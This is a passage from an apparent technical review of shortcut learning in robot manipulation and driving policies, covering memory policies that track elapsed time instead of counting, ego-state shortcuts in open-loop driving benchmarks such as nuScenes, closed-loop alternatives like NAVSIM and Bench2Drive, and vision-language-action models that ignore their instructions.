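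These comparisons used a version of the method modified to train the encoder on the whole history. The researchers had found that training the encoder on current images alone and then keeping it fixed lowered the share of correct presses in the fixed-password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that a fixed encoder helped on most tasks, with or without past-token prediction. In that study, longer histories didn't always help, even when policies predicted past actions. The two studies used different network designs, so it isn't clear whether fixing the encoder helps in general.

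### Using the vision-language model only in training

*Workspace Models* also uses a VLM to select what the policy should remember, but only during training. One VLM marks the frames in which something important happened, and another points to the relevant objects in them. An encoder then compresses all the frames so far into a short code, and a second network learns to reconstruct the marked image patches from that code. After that, the encoder stays fixed, and a diffusion policy learns to act from its codes and the robot's joint positions.

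The researchers compared the workspace policy with their own version of keyframe selection on three simulated tasks and one real one, including putting exactly five cubes into a bowl that hides them. The workspace policy succeeded in 91.5% of trials on average, and the keyframe policy in 66.8%. The workspace policy took about 49 milliseconds to compute the next chunk, compared with 200 to 300 for the keyframe policy and 41 for a policy with almost no memory.

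In many of its failures, the keyframe policy chose the right drawer but narrowly missed the handle or froze while opening it, so forgetting was not the cause. Timing seems to be one cause. The policy did better when the researchers randomly shifted the training keyframes slightly than when they used the exact moments of the events, but larger shifts made it worse again. Even a handful of keyframes can therefore create a coverage problem, because a policy trained only on images from exactly the right moment does badly when the detector picks one slightly earlier or later.

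This fits the coverage account, but the workspace encoder's success limits how much that account can explain. The encoder receives the full history, trains on the same kind of expert demonstrations and learns what to remember from an auxiliary loss, much like the network that learned to count button presses. The workspace policy receives only the compressed code, which may matter because it has no direct access to anything else in the past images. The tasks and training targets also differed, so the comparison can't show which change made the loss useful. In the earlier toy problem, where an agent sees a signal once and must act on it later, a policy with the full history got worse as the required memory grew, and more demonstrations appeared to stop helping at some point.

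### A pause that counts as progress

While nothing goes wrong, the number of successes equals the number of attempts, and both rise with the time since the start. Zhang and An (2026) found in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* that a vision-language-action model used elapsed time instead of counting.

The experiments used RoboMME, a simulated benchmark of tasks that require memory. In PickXtimes, a robot has to move a cube to a target the instructed number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it carries the cube back and forth between two targets up to three times. The benchmark's strongest released policy keeps 32 past frames in memory, spaced evenly over the run so far, each with a time stamp.

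Zhang and An made the robot stop twice for five seconds, which changes nothing about the task. The released policy's successes in PickXtimes fell from 47 to 16 of 50, and it nearly always failed by pressing the button too soon. The pauses did no harm when the task required only one repetition, but the policy failed every time when it required two or more. Rolling the wrist back and forth for the same length of time reduced successes as much as standing still.

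To check whether the pauses had disturbed the robot physically, the researchers repeated them while keeping the pause frames out of the policy's memory and stopping its clock. The success rate returned to about its original level. They also trained a new policy without any timestamps. The table gives successes out of 50.

| Policy and task | No pause | Two pauses | Two pauses, hidden from memory |
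|---|---|---|---|
| Released policy, PickXtimes | 47 | 16 | 45 |
| Released policy, SwingXtimes | 44 | 10 | 47 |
| No time stamps, PickXtimes | 42 | 21 | 44 |
| No time stamps, SwingXtimes | 47 | 14 | 46 |

A policy would use the time step because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace and almost never contain an idle stretch. A rule based only on the time step therefore gives the correct number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases in PickXtimes and 80% in SwingXtimes. Similar rules were right in more than 92% of cases for three-repetition demonstrations from two real robot datasets.

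Changing the time stamps without adding a pause shows that the policy used them. In PickXtimes, multiplying the stamps by 1.5 reduced successes from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. Multiplying them by 0.5 mostly caused extra repetitions. With two 15-second pauses, a policy trained with time stamps usually pressed after one repetition, however many the task required, so it was responding to the length of the pauses rather than their number.

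Removing the time stamps didn't solve the problem because the pauses still fill part of the policy's memory. Five seconds is 100 steps in this simulator. After 450 steps of work and 200 of pausing, about 10 of the 32 evenly spaced frames show the robot standing still. When the researchers filled 12 places in the memory with such frames, without any actual pause, the policy without time stamps fell from 42 successes to 24. Filling the same places with repeated frames of real work did no significant harm. It is unclear which property of the idle frames the policy responds to.

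### Training with pauses or changing the memory

If the demonstrations cover too few histories, adding pauses to the training data should help. Zhang and An inserted artificial pauses into the memory for 80% of the training examples, advancing the time stamps as a real pause would. The resulting policy could no longer count well. In SwingXtimes, it had 19 successes when tested without pauses, compared with 46 for the same training without added pauses, and 10 when tested with them. In PickXtimes, pauses during testing no longer made a difference, but the policy succeeded only about half the time. Adding fewer pauses to the training data harmed counting less but gave little protection against pauses during testing.

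A faster clock no longer hurt the policy trained with the larger dose, so the policy had probably stopped using elapsed time without learning another way to count. Adding the missing histories made performance worse, which is some evidence against a simple version of the coverage account. However, the added histories covered only pauses, and the researchers trained only one network for each dose.

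The researchers also changed how the memory of an already trained policy stores events. If the arm returned to an earlier pose, with the rest of the scene unchanged and no contact made or broken in between, the method reduced the interval to one frame and renumbered the remaining frames. With two pauses, successes rose from 17 to 34 in PickXtimes and from 10 to 30 in SwingXtimes, recovering at least half of the loss in each task.

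The rule can mark real steps of a task as empty, because a robot that puts down a cube and returns to pick it up again has also come back to an earlier pose. In the recorded PickXtimes demonstrations, 116 of the 191 intervals that a version of the rule marked as empty contained a real step. The method also relies on exact contact and image data from the simulator. Ignoring pauses would be wrong in tasks where duration matters, such as pressing a button at the right moment.

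The researchers applied the same interruptions to other memory designs, except that the pauses were five seconds instead of 15 for SimpleMemVLA and LTM-π, which come from separate projects. The table gives successes out of 50 in PickXtimes.

| What the memory keeps | No interruption | Pauses | Wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames spaced evenly in time | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Image regions where pixels changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
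| Keyframes from completed steps | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Written list of completed steps | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Every frame, twice a second (SimpleMemVLA) | 50 | 47 | 38 |
| One entry per time step (LTM-π) | 50 | 7 | 15 |
| Nothing | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The two memories organised by completed steps were unaffected, which supports the idea behind keyframes. But the written list failed almost completely in SwingXtimes, and the keyframe memory counted less well than the strongest policy without interruptions. SimpleMemVLA doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it adds frames at a steady rate and still handled pauses well. Two runs of the same condition differed by as many as eight successes, so small gaps in the table mean little.

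### Shortcuts other than the previous action

Relying on elapsed time is a different shortcut from copying the previous action. During a pause, the most recent action is to stay still, so a copycat policy would stay still afterwards. These policies instead went back to work and finished too early. A method that removes only the previous action from the memory, such as Wen and colleagues' adversary, would leave the elapsed time in it. Keeping only what changes in the image would not be enough either, as the wrist movements show.

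An ordinary closed-loop test would also miss this shortcut. In 850 runs without added interruptions, the robot never paused by itself, so the policies could score well on a memory benchmark by tracking elapsed time. Real robots stop for reasons outside the policy's control, such as a slow planner or an operator holding them. Zhang and An did not test real robots, and they don't know how often such stops occur in use.

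### Where history now helps

History is clearly useful for tasks that can't be done without it. In the 34 PickXtimes runs that required at least two repetitions, the strongest memory policy succeeded 31 times, while the same basic model without memory succeeded twice. The memory helped even though it partly recorded the time.

A long history can also improve policies on more general manipulation tasks. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, compress everything the robot has observed so far with a state-space model, a network that updates a fixed-size summary with each new observation. They train the summary to help predict the next observation and give it to the policy along with the most recent observations. On six long simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 53% with a history of 10 observations to 60% with 20 and 71.3% with the full history.

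The gain over the best short-history design was smaller. That design, a transformer that compares all the observations in its window directly, reached 68% with 10 observations and did not improve with more. The 71.3% result is therefore only weak evidence that the tasks need a long history, though it shows that the kind of network that achieved it can use one without harm. The tests also used the same conditions as the demonstrations, so they may not have produced many unfamiliar histories.

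On a real robot, Guan and colleagues found a clearer advantage on tasks that require keeping track of progress. Their policy succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 30% for a similar policy without the long history. The gap was largest on a task where the robot had to tap a target three times and return to its starting position. Their policy succeeded in 85% of 20 trials on that task, and the other policy succeeded in 15% of 20. They trained their policy on only 50 demonstrations per task. Some of the remaining failures were errors in locating, grasping or placing objects, which a better memory doesn't prevent.

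## Whether a low open-loop error shows that a planner can drive

Learned driving planners are expensive and risky to run on the road, so for several years researchers compared them mainly by open-loop scores on recorded driving, usually from the nuScenes dataset. A dispute about those scores began in 2023, when two groups showed that a planner with no camera input could match the best published results.

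### The nuScenes test

nuScenes contains about 1,000 clips of real driving, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and has an annotated frame every half second. For each frame, the planner predicts the car's position at six points over the next three seconds. Most planners receive camera images and a command (left, straight or right), and many also receive the ego state, which here means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn.

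The test produces two numbers. The L2 error is the distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions. The collision rate is how often a box the size of the car, placed at each predicted point, overlaps the recorded position of another vehicle or a pedestrian.

A car can't change its speed or direction much in three seconds of ordinary driving, so its current motion nearly determines its path over that time. Suppose a planner without cameras predicts that a car on a straight road will continue at 10 m/s. If the driver accelerates gently, at 0.5 m/s², the predicted position falls behind the car by ½ × 0.5 × t², which is 0.25 m after one second, 1 m after two and 2.25 m after three.

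The average of those three errors is 1.17 m. Some researchers instead average the error over all the points up to one, two and three seconds, then average the three results, which gives 0.52 m for the same plan. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the official code for the planners ST-P3 and VAD computes the scores differently from UniAD's.

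Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 4 m/s². Before the driver brakes, the planner without cameras still predicts a constant 10 m/s. The table uses the second averaging method.

| Time until the driver brakes | L2 error of the planner without cameras |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 0.03 m |
| 2.0 seconds | 0.14 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.43 m |
| 1.0 second | 1.04 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.19 m |

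Once the driver brakes, the planner can predict the stop from the deceleration in the ego state. If it does so perfectly and makes no other errors, its average error over the clip's 34 usable frames is 0.11 m. (The last three seconds are excluded because they have no complete future path to compare with.) If the same planner drove the car, the car would never start braking and would hit the pedestrian.

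### A small network without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that takes 21 numbers as input, covering the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity, its acceleration and the driving command. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units predicts the car's path from these numbers.

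| Planner | Cameras | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent path only | No | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Path and acceleration | No | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Path, acceleration and velocity | No | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| Path, acceleration, velocity and command | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, larger version | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The full network's L2 error was about 20% lower than VAD's, although VAD received the same information plus camera images. The comparison with UniAD is less fair, because Zhai and colleagues copied UniAD's score from an earlier paper and computed their own with ST-P3's code.

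VAD had a lower collision rate, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is only two or three of 4,819 test samples. They also found that the usual method of computing collisions makes vehicles and pedestrians slightly too large, because it draws them on a grid of half-metre squares. On that grid, about 2% of the recorded human paths count as collisions, although the human drivers hit nothing. This false collision rate is far larger than the difference in collision rate between any two planners in the table.

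The command also reveals part of the path that the planner has to predict, because it is set to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world, but they expect planners that use cameras to do better eventually.

### Removing the cameras or changing the speed

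Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to the toy model's use of the past path as an input. In the recordings, that path comes from the human driver, whereas a planner in control would have to use the path it had driven itself. Their network, Ego-MLP, omits the past path and keeps the velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and command. They scored it and the published planners with the same code.

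The paper also added the curb collision rate, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. In the table, "partial" means that the network uses the ego state only to build its overhead view of the scene, and "full" means that it also uses the ego state to plan the path.

| Planner | Ego state | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
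| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Full | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | None | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Partial | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Full | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | None | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Full | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

Always driving straight gave a lower L2 error than the camera-only versions of UniAD and VAD, partly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. The camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP only when their planning module also received the ego state. In the "partial" version of VAD, the ego state entered through a component that VAD and UniAD both borrowed to build the overhead view. Li and colleagues say researchers often overlook this route, so a planner may use the ego state even when its designers have kept it out of the planning module.

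Replacing all of VAD's camera images with blank ones left it unable to detect any objects, but raised its L2 error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. A version trained without the ego state had an error of 1.25 m with camera images and 4.33 m with blank ones, so it had learned to use the images for planning, whereas the version with the ego state mostly had not.

They also changed the reported speed without changing the images. Halving the speed raised the error to 3.19 m, multiplying it by 1.5 raised the error to 3.20 m, and setting it to zero raised the error to 6.16 m. The error grows almost in proportion to the change in speed, as it would for a planner that multiplies speed by time.

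This second test is weaker evidence of a fault than the blank-image test. A good planner should also respond to its speed, because one second later a car travelling at 15 m/s can't be where a car travelling at 10 m/s would be. Li and colleagues consider the path that VAD predicts wildly impractical when its speed input is 100 m/s, but no car at that speed could stop within three seconds.

More surprisingly, a planner can score worse on the benchmark after learning to recognise the road layout, even though it collides less in turns. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner without the ego state, then trained it again with the extra task of recognising the road layout. The extra task raised the L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 m and the overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. But the collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and the overall curb collision rate fell from 4.26%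 to 2.60%. Turns make up only 13% of the test, so the overall collision rate hides the improvement there.

The new curb collision rate can also mislead, because a stationary car never crosses a curb. VAD's rate was lowest, at 1.23%, when Li and colleagues set its speed to zero. The old collision rate was also easy to improve in ways that made other results worse. UniAD's optional step that moves the predicted path away from other vehicles lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

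### Better forecasts and worse driving

The nuScenes experiments show that a planner can score well without perceiving its surroundings, but they don't test how any of the planners drive. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested each planner in both open loop and closed loop. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, in which planners receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds.

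The open-loop score measures how closely the planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rates the planner's own driving in simulation, combining collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The closed-loop scores below come from the version of the simulator in which other vehicles react.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
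|---|---|---|
| Small network, current ego state only | 69 | 51 |
| Small network, with two seconds of history | 72 | 38 |
| Small network, with the centre line of the route | 85 | 54 |
| Small network, with both | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned, no ego state) | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules with simulation) | 42 | 92 |

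The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula more than twenty years old that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead. It predicted human driving poorly but drove better than every learned planner in the study. In one scenario, it took a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score although it stayed safely on the road. The small network predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, it extrapolated its own errors and eventually left the road.

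The second row looks like the copycat problem, because adding history improved the forecast slightly but lowered the driving score by 13 points. With the centre line available, history no longer lowered this score, though it reduced the score by three points in the version where other vehicles replay their recorded movements. A clear indication of where to go may make the network less likely to extend its past path.

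Dauner and colleagues also raised a planner's open-loop score without changing how it drove. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they let a learned network adjust PDM-Closed's plans after that point. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop score stayed at 92. When they let the network adjust the first two seconds too, the open-loop score reached 87, but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

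PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metrics, so its score of 92 partly reflects prior knowledge of how the test is scored. All the planners also had perfect perception, which no real car has. Dauner and colleagues ran these tests in one simulator, where reactive vehicles keep strictly to the centre of their lanes and behave too passively.

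### Scoring plans by their consequences

One reply was to keep the recordings and change the score. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives a planner real camera images once and asks for a path over the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

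NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either fault makes the whole score 0. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a safe rule-based planner could achieve. TTC measures whether the car would avoid hitting anything soon if it kept its speed and heading, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 60% of the possible progress and has no other faults scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83.

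NAVSIM's developers also removed the easy scenes. On the unfiltered data, keeping a constant speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human driver. The developers discarded scenes in which this rule scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. The rule's score then fell to 22%, and the human's rose to 95%. The fall is partly automatic, since the filter selects scenes that the rule handles badly, but learned planners without cameras were also uncompetitive on the filtered scenes. The developers derive the driving command from the map rather than from the recorded future, so the command does not reveal the future path as it does in nuScenes.

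NAVSIM still can't show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, because the planner gets no feedback on its first four seconds of driving. NAVSIM also penalises standing still only mildly. Under its scoring formula, a car that doesn't move can get no progress points and still score 7/12, or 0.58.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a second version, which adds a second round of four seconds that starts from artificial views near the human driver's path. It also adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Its scores correlate strongly with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, particularly for learned planners. But *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the developers render the views in advance, so the planner never sees a view that its own plan produced.

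Wang and colleagues found that closed-loop driving had almost no relationship with L2 error but a much stronger one with the NAVSIM score. Across eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. The progress term alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision term had a correlation of only 0.45, probably because all eight planners scored at least 97.8% on it and so hardly differed.

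The correlation may partly reflect general improvement over time, because later planners tend to be better at everything. Individual ranks also differ between the two benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision scores and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the Bench2Drive protocol they used reports slow driving as a separate score instead of deducting points for it.

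Planners have also started to train on the metrics the benchmark uses to score them, which can weaken it as a test. According to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), studies in photorealistic simulators show that open-loop gains do not reliably improve closed-loop safety, and that fine-tuning on open-loop rewards can trade safety margin for progress.

### Letting the planner drive

Bench2Drive runs planners in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenarios such as merging, overtaking or emergency braking. Each route is about 150 metres long (*iPad*, 2025), compared with 7 to 10 kilometres on the earlier CARLA leaderboard (*AdaWM*, 2025). The short routes test one skill at a time. On the long routes, almost every planner made some mistake, so it was difficult to tell what each one could do.

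The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits each of these infractions once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that commits no infractions but stops for no reason 60 metres into a 150-metre route and never starts again, as in the inertia problem, scores 40.

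Bench2Drive catches failures that open-loop tests miss. Of seven planners evaluated on it, UniAD had the lowest open-loop L2 error, 0.73 m, but its closed-loop driving score was 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and a driving score of 65.9.

But the scores depend on more than the planner. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 when slow driving reduces the driving score and 73.9 when it doesn't. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one trained model's score ranged from 69.5 to 74.3 and its success rate from 40% to 49%, depending on the settings used to choose its target speed. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises the comfort score, which counts a segment of 20 steps as uncomfortable if a single step exceeds a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. A stuck car would presumably pass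 this test.

CARLA's images come from a game engine, and *LaWanle* objects that a planner can overfit to CARLA's look and its few scripted scenes. Newer simulators rebuild real recorded streets in 3D and render what the planner's cameras would see from wherever it has driven. One of these, HUGSIM, also lets the surrounding vehicles react. *LaWanle* notes that benchmarks of this kind mainly report scores for whole routes, which can hide a weakness in one manoeuvre.

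Open-loop error can be useful in some comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop loss as the researchers added data and computing power to one family of networks. The relationship did not hold between different families. Open-loop loss may therefore help a team that is only scaling up its own design, but it is most misleading on a leaderboard of unrelated designs. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from real recordings and one from a simulator that reacts to the planner.

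### Changing the goal but not the history

A copycat planner may go undetected even in a closed-loop test if the route continues the way the car was already going. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore kept each car's first second of history and changed where it had to go.

Causality9k is a benchmark of about 9,096 scenarios built from 3,888 scenarios in Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Each new goal is another place on the map that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lane, and is as far from the start as the original goal. A run succeeds if the car comes within two metres of its goal.

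The tested planner, MTR, is an imitation-trained network that proposes six possible paths. When it followed its most probable path in closed loop, it reached the goal in 51.0% of runs on the original scenarios and 20.6% on Causality9k. This drop was to be expected because MTR receives no goal. If it reached 51% of the original goals and none of the new ones, it would score about 21.8% on Causality9k, which includes both.

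In the fairer test, MTR could use whichever of its six paths ended nearest to the goal, and it succeeded in 30.8% of runs. So it often had no path to the new goal, even with six to choose from. Some of the new goals may also be unnatural for a car that is already moving fast or in the wrong lane, which would lower any planner's score. A version that combined MTR's features with reinforcement learning succeeded in 49.6% of runs, but it left the road in 26.8%, compared with 8.9% for MTR, and collided more often.

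The control experiments show that the simulator's setup can change the result substantially. When Zhou and colleagues had the car replay the human driver's own path, it reached the goal in 99.8% of runs if the other vehicles also replayed theirs, but collided in 17.6% if they followed the Intelligent Driver Model. MTR's success rate on the original scenarios was 9.3% when the car moved directly to each predicted next position, within the limits of a simple model of how cars turn, and 51.0% when a controller first smoothed the predicted path.

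Zhou and colleagues count 44.7% of MTR's runs on Causality9k as "stuck", even with the choice of paths. This category covers every run in which the car did not succeed, collide or leave the road, so it includes cars that drove safely to the wrong place as well as cars that stood still.

### Driving models that use language

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models. Their pretraining on images and text might lead them to use the camera images, but they often receive the ego state too and could rely on that instead.

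*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well the vision-language models on which such planners are built could classify the car's current speed and predict its future speed, with and without a hint stating the current speed. Correct hints helped every model classify the current speed and all but one predict the future speed. When six models were given a random wrong speed, they scored worse than chance. They had largely repeated the hint without checking it against the images. When the models were asked for numbers, their answers followed the car's own speed much more closely than the speed of the vehicle they were asked about.

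A low score on such a test has two possible causes, which *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* separates. The network may not have detected the hazard in the image, or it may have detected the hazard without this affecting the planned path. More training on object recognition would address only the first cause. The blank-camera experiment on VAD can't distinguish the two, but VAD detected objects reasonably well when its images were intact, so at least some of the information was available to its planner.

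### The case for keeping the ego state

Li and colleagues say they don't oppose using the ego state. A planner needs to know the car's speed to decide when to brake. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 50 metres from 20 m/s. Given the same image of a lorry stopped 40 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 m/s may not need to brake yet, but one travelling at 20 m/s needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop in time.

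The ego state also improved the scores that Ego-MLP could not match. Full ego state lowered UniAD's curb collision rate from 1.93% to 1.59%, compared with 2.93% for Ego-MLP. The correct hints in *Speed in the Blind Spot* helped nearly all the models predict future speed, which is what a planner would use them for.

Removing the ego state isn't a reliable fix, because a planner can also infer the vehicle's speed from several camera frames. The best evidence for removal is PlanCNN, which received no ego state and had the best closed-loop score of the learned planners in Dauner and colleagues' study. They suggest that the missing ego state explains its success, but PlanCNN also represents the scene differently from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the ego state.

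Some designers weaken the shortcut instead of removing the input. The planner in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) receives four ego-state values and randomly drops them at a rate of 0.5 during training, much as history dropout does with the past path. *VLGA* (2026) describes a planner that can use either the true ego state or its own estimate from the cameras, with the same trained weights. Comparing its scores in the two modes shows how much it depends on the speed input more cleanly than comparing separately trained planners would.

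## Whether manipulation policies act on the right cues

A driving planner can forecast well from the car's speed without using its cameras. Similarly, a robot arm's policy can complete a familiar task without using the instruction, or reach an object's usual position without looking for the object. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most vision-language-action models (VLAs) for manipulation receive only the current camera images, instruction and joint readings. This section therefore mostly covers cues that a policy can use without memory.

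### When the scene gives away the task

Suppose 50 recordings show a table with a can of soup and a bottle of ketchup, and the instruction in all 50 is to pick up the soup. The operator reached for the soup because of the instruction. A policy that reaches for the soup whenever it sees this table predicts the same actions as one that follows the instruction, so both have the same training loss. As with the brake light, testing on held-out recordings can't distinguish the two policies.

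Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, a camera observation $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the images alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If a table always comes with the same instruction, the second factor is 1 for every recorded action, so the images alone are enough to predict the action.

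A designer can't mask the scene the way they could mask a brake light, because the policy needs the images to find the soup. The problem is that the policy uses the scene to decide which task to do.

### Removing or changing the instruction

Most tests of this problem use LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, in which a simulated arm moves household objects. Fang and colleagues ran three published models on it with and without the instruction: OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open model, and π0 and π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates in percent.

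| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know which task to do. A policy that always did the same task would score 10%, which is about what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did as well without the instruction as with it.

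In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction in the Object suite. However, they report a large drop only in the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues measured a small one. The shared scene is a good reason to expect the drop in Goal, but the two studies don't agree on it.

If a policy succeeds without words, it doesn't need them. Failure is harder to interpret, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. π0 may have failed for that reason, so its failure doesn't show that it uses the meaning of the words.

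A better test keeps the scene and changes the instruction. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair LIBERO's table layouts with new but feasible instructions, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. For both the requested task and the task the robot had practised in that scene, they recorded how often it touched the target object and how often it completed the task. The gripper can touch both objects in one run, so a single run can count towards both touch rates.

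| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched practised object | Completed practised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

π0 seemed to depend on the instruction when Fang and colleagues removed it, but with a new instruction it still completed the old task in 45% of runs. Fei and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in an instruction. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

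The problem also appears on real robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and one of each of two alternatives. In a scene with three identical white cups, the robot touched the left cup in only 20% of the trials that requested it, and the right cup in only 30%.

*LA4VLA* (2026) describes the reverse test, which removes or swaps the image while keeping a short instruction such as "lower the object" fixed. If the policy moves in the direction suggested by the new image instead of the one in the instruction, it is probably relying on visual cues.

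### Changing the scene and keeping the task

Fei and colleagues instead kept the task and changed the conditions around it. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, has 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, with seven types of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The table shows success rates for four models.

| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus overall | New camera viewpoint | New starting pose | New wording | New background |
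|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 93.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

Models with nearly the same score on the original benchmark differed by more than 25 points on the altered one. Fei and colleagues also found that two changes at once hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict.

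The moderate drops for new wording do not necessarily mean that the policies followed the instructions. The new instructions were longer or less direct but still asked for the same task, so a policy that ignored language would lose nothing. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were ignoring language and therefore went on to blank and replace the instructions.

Of the two kinds of layout change, adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, including π0, but moving the target sharply lowered their success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like. That is plausible, but the drop in success doesn't establish it on its own, because a new position also requires arm movements that the demonstrations may not contain.

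Newer models keep more of their original scores. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a drop from 98.2% to 87.8%, though the lower score was still 2.1 points above that of π0.5, the strongest competitor. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

These gains are evidence that the models are robust to changed conditions, but not that they follow instructions, because every LIBERO-Plus variant keeps the original task.

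### Telling a wrong cue from an unfamiliar image

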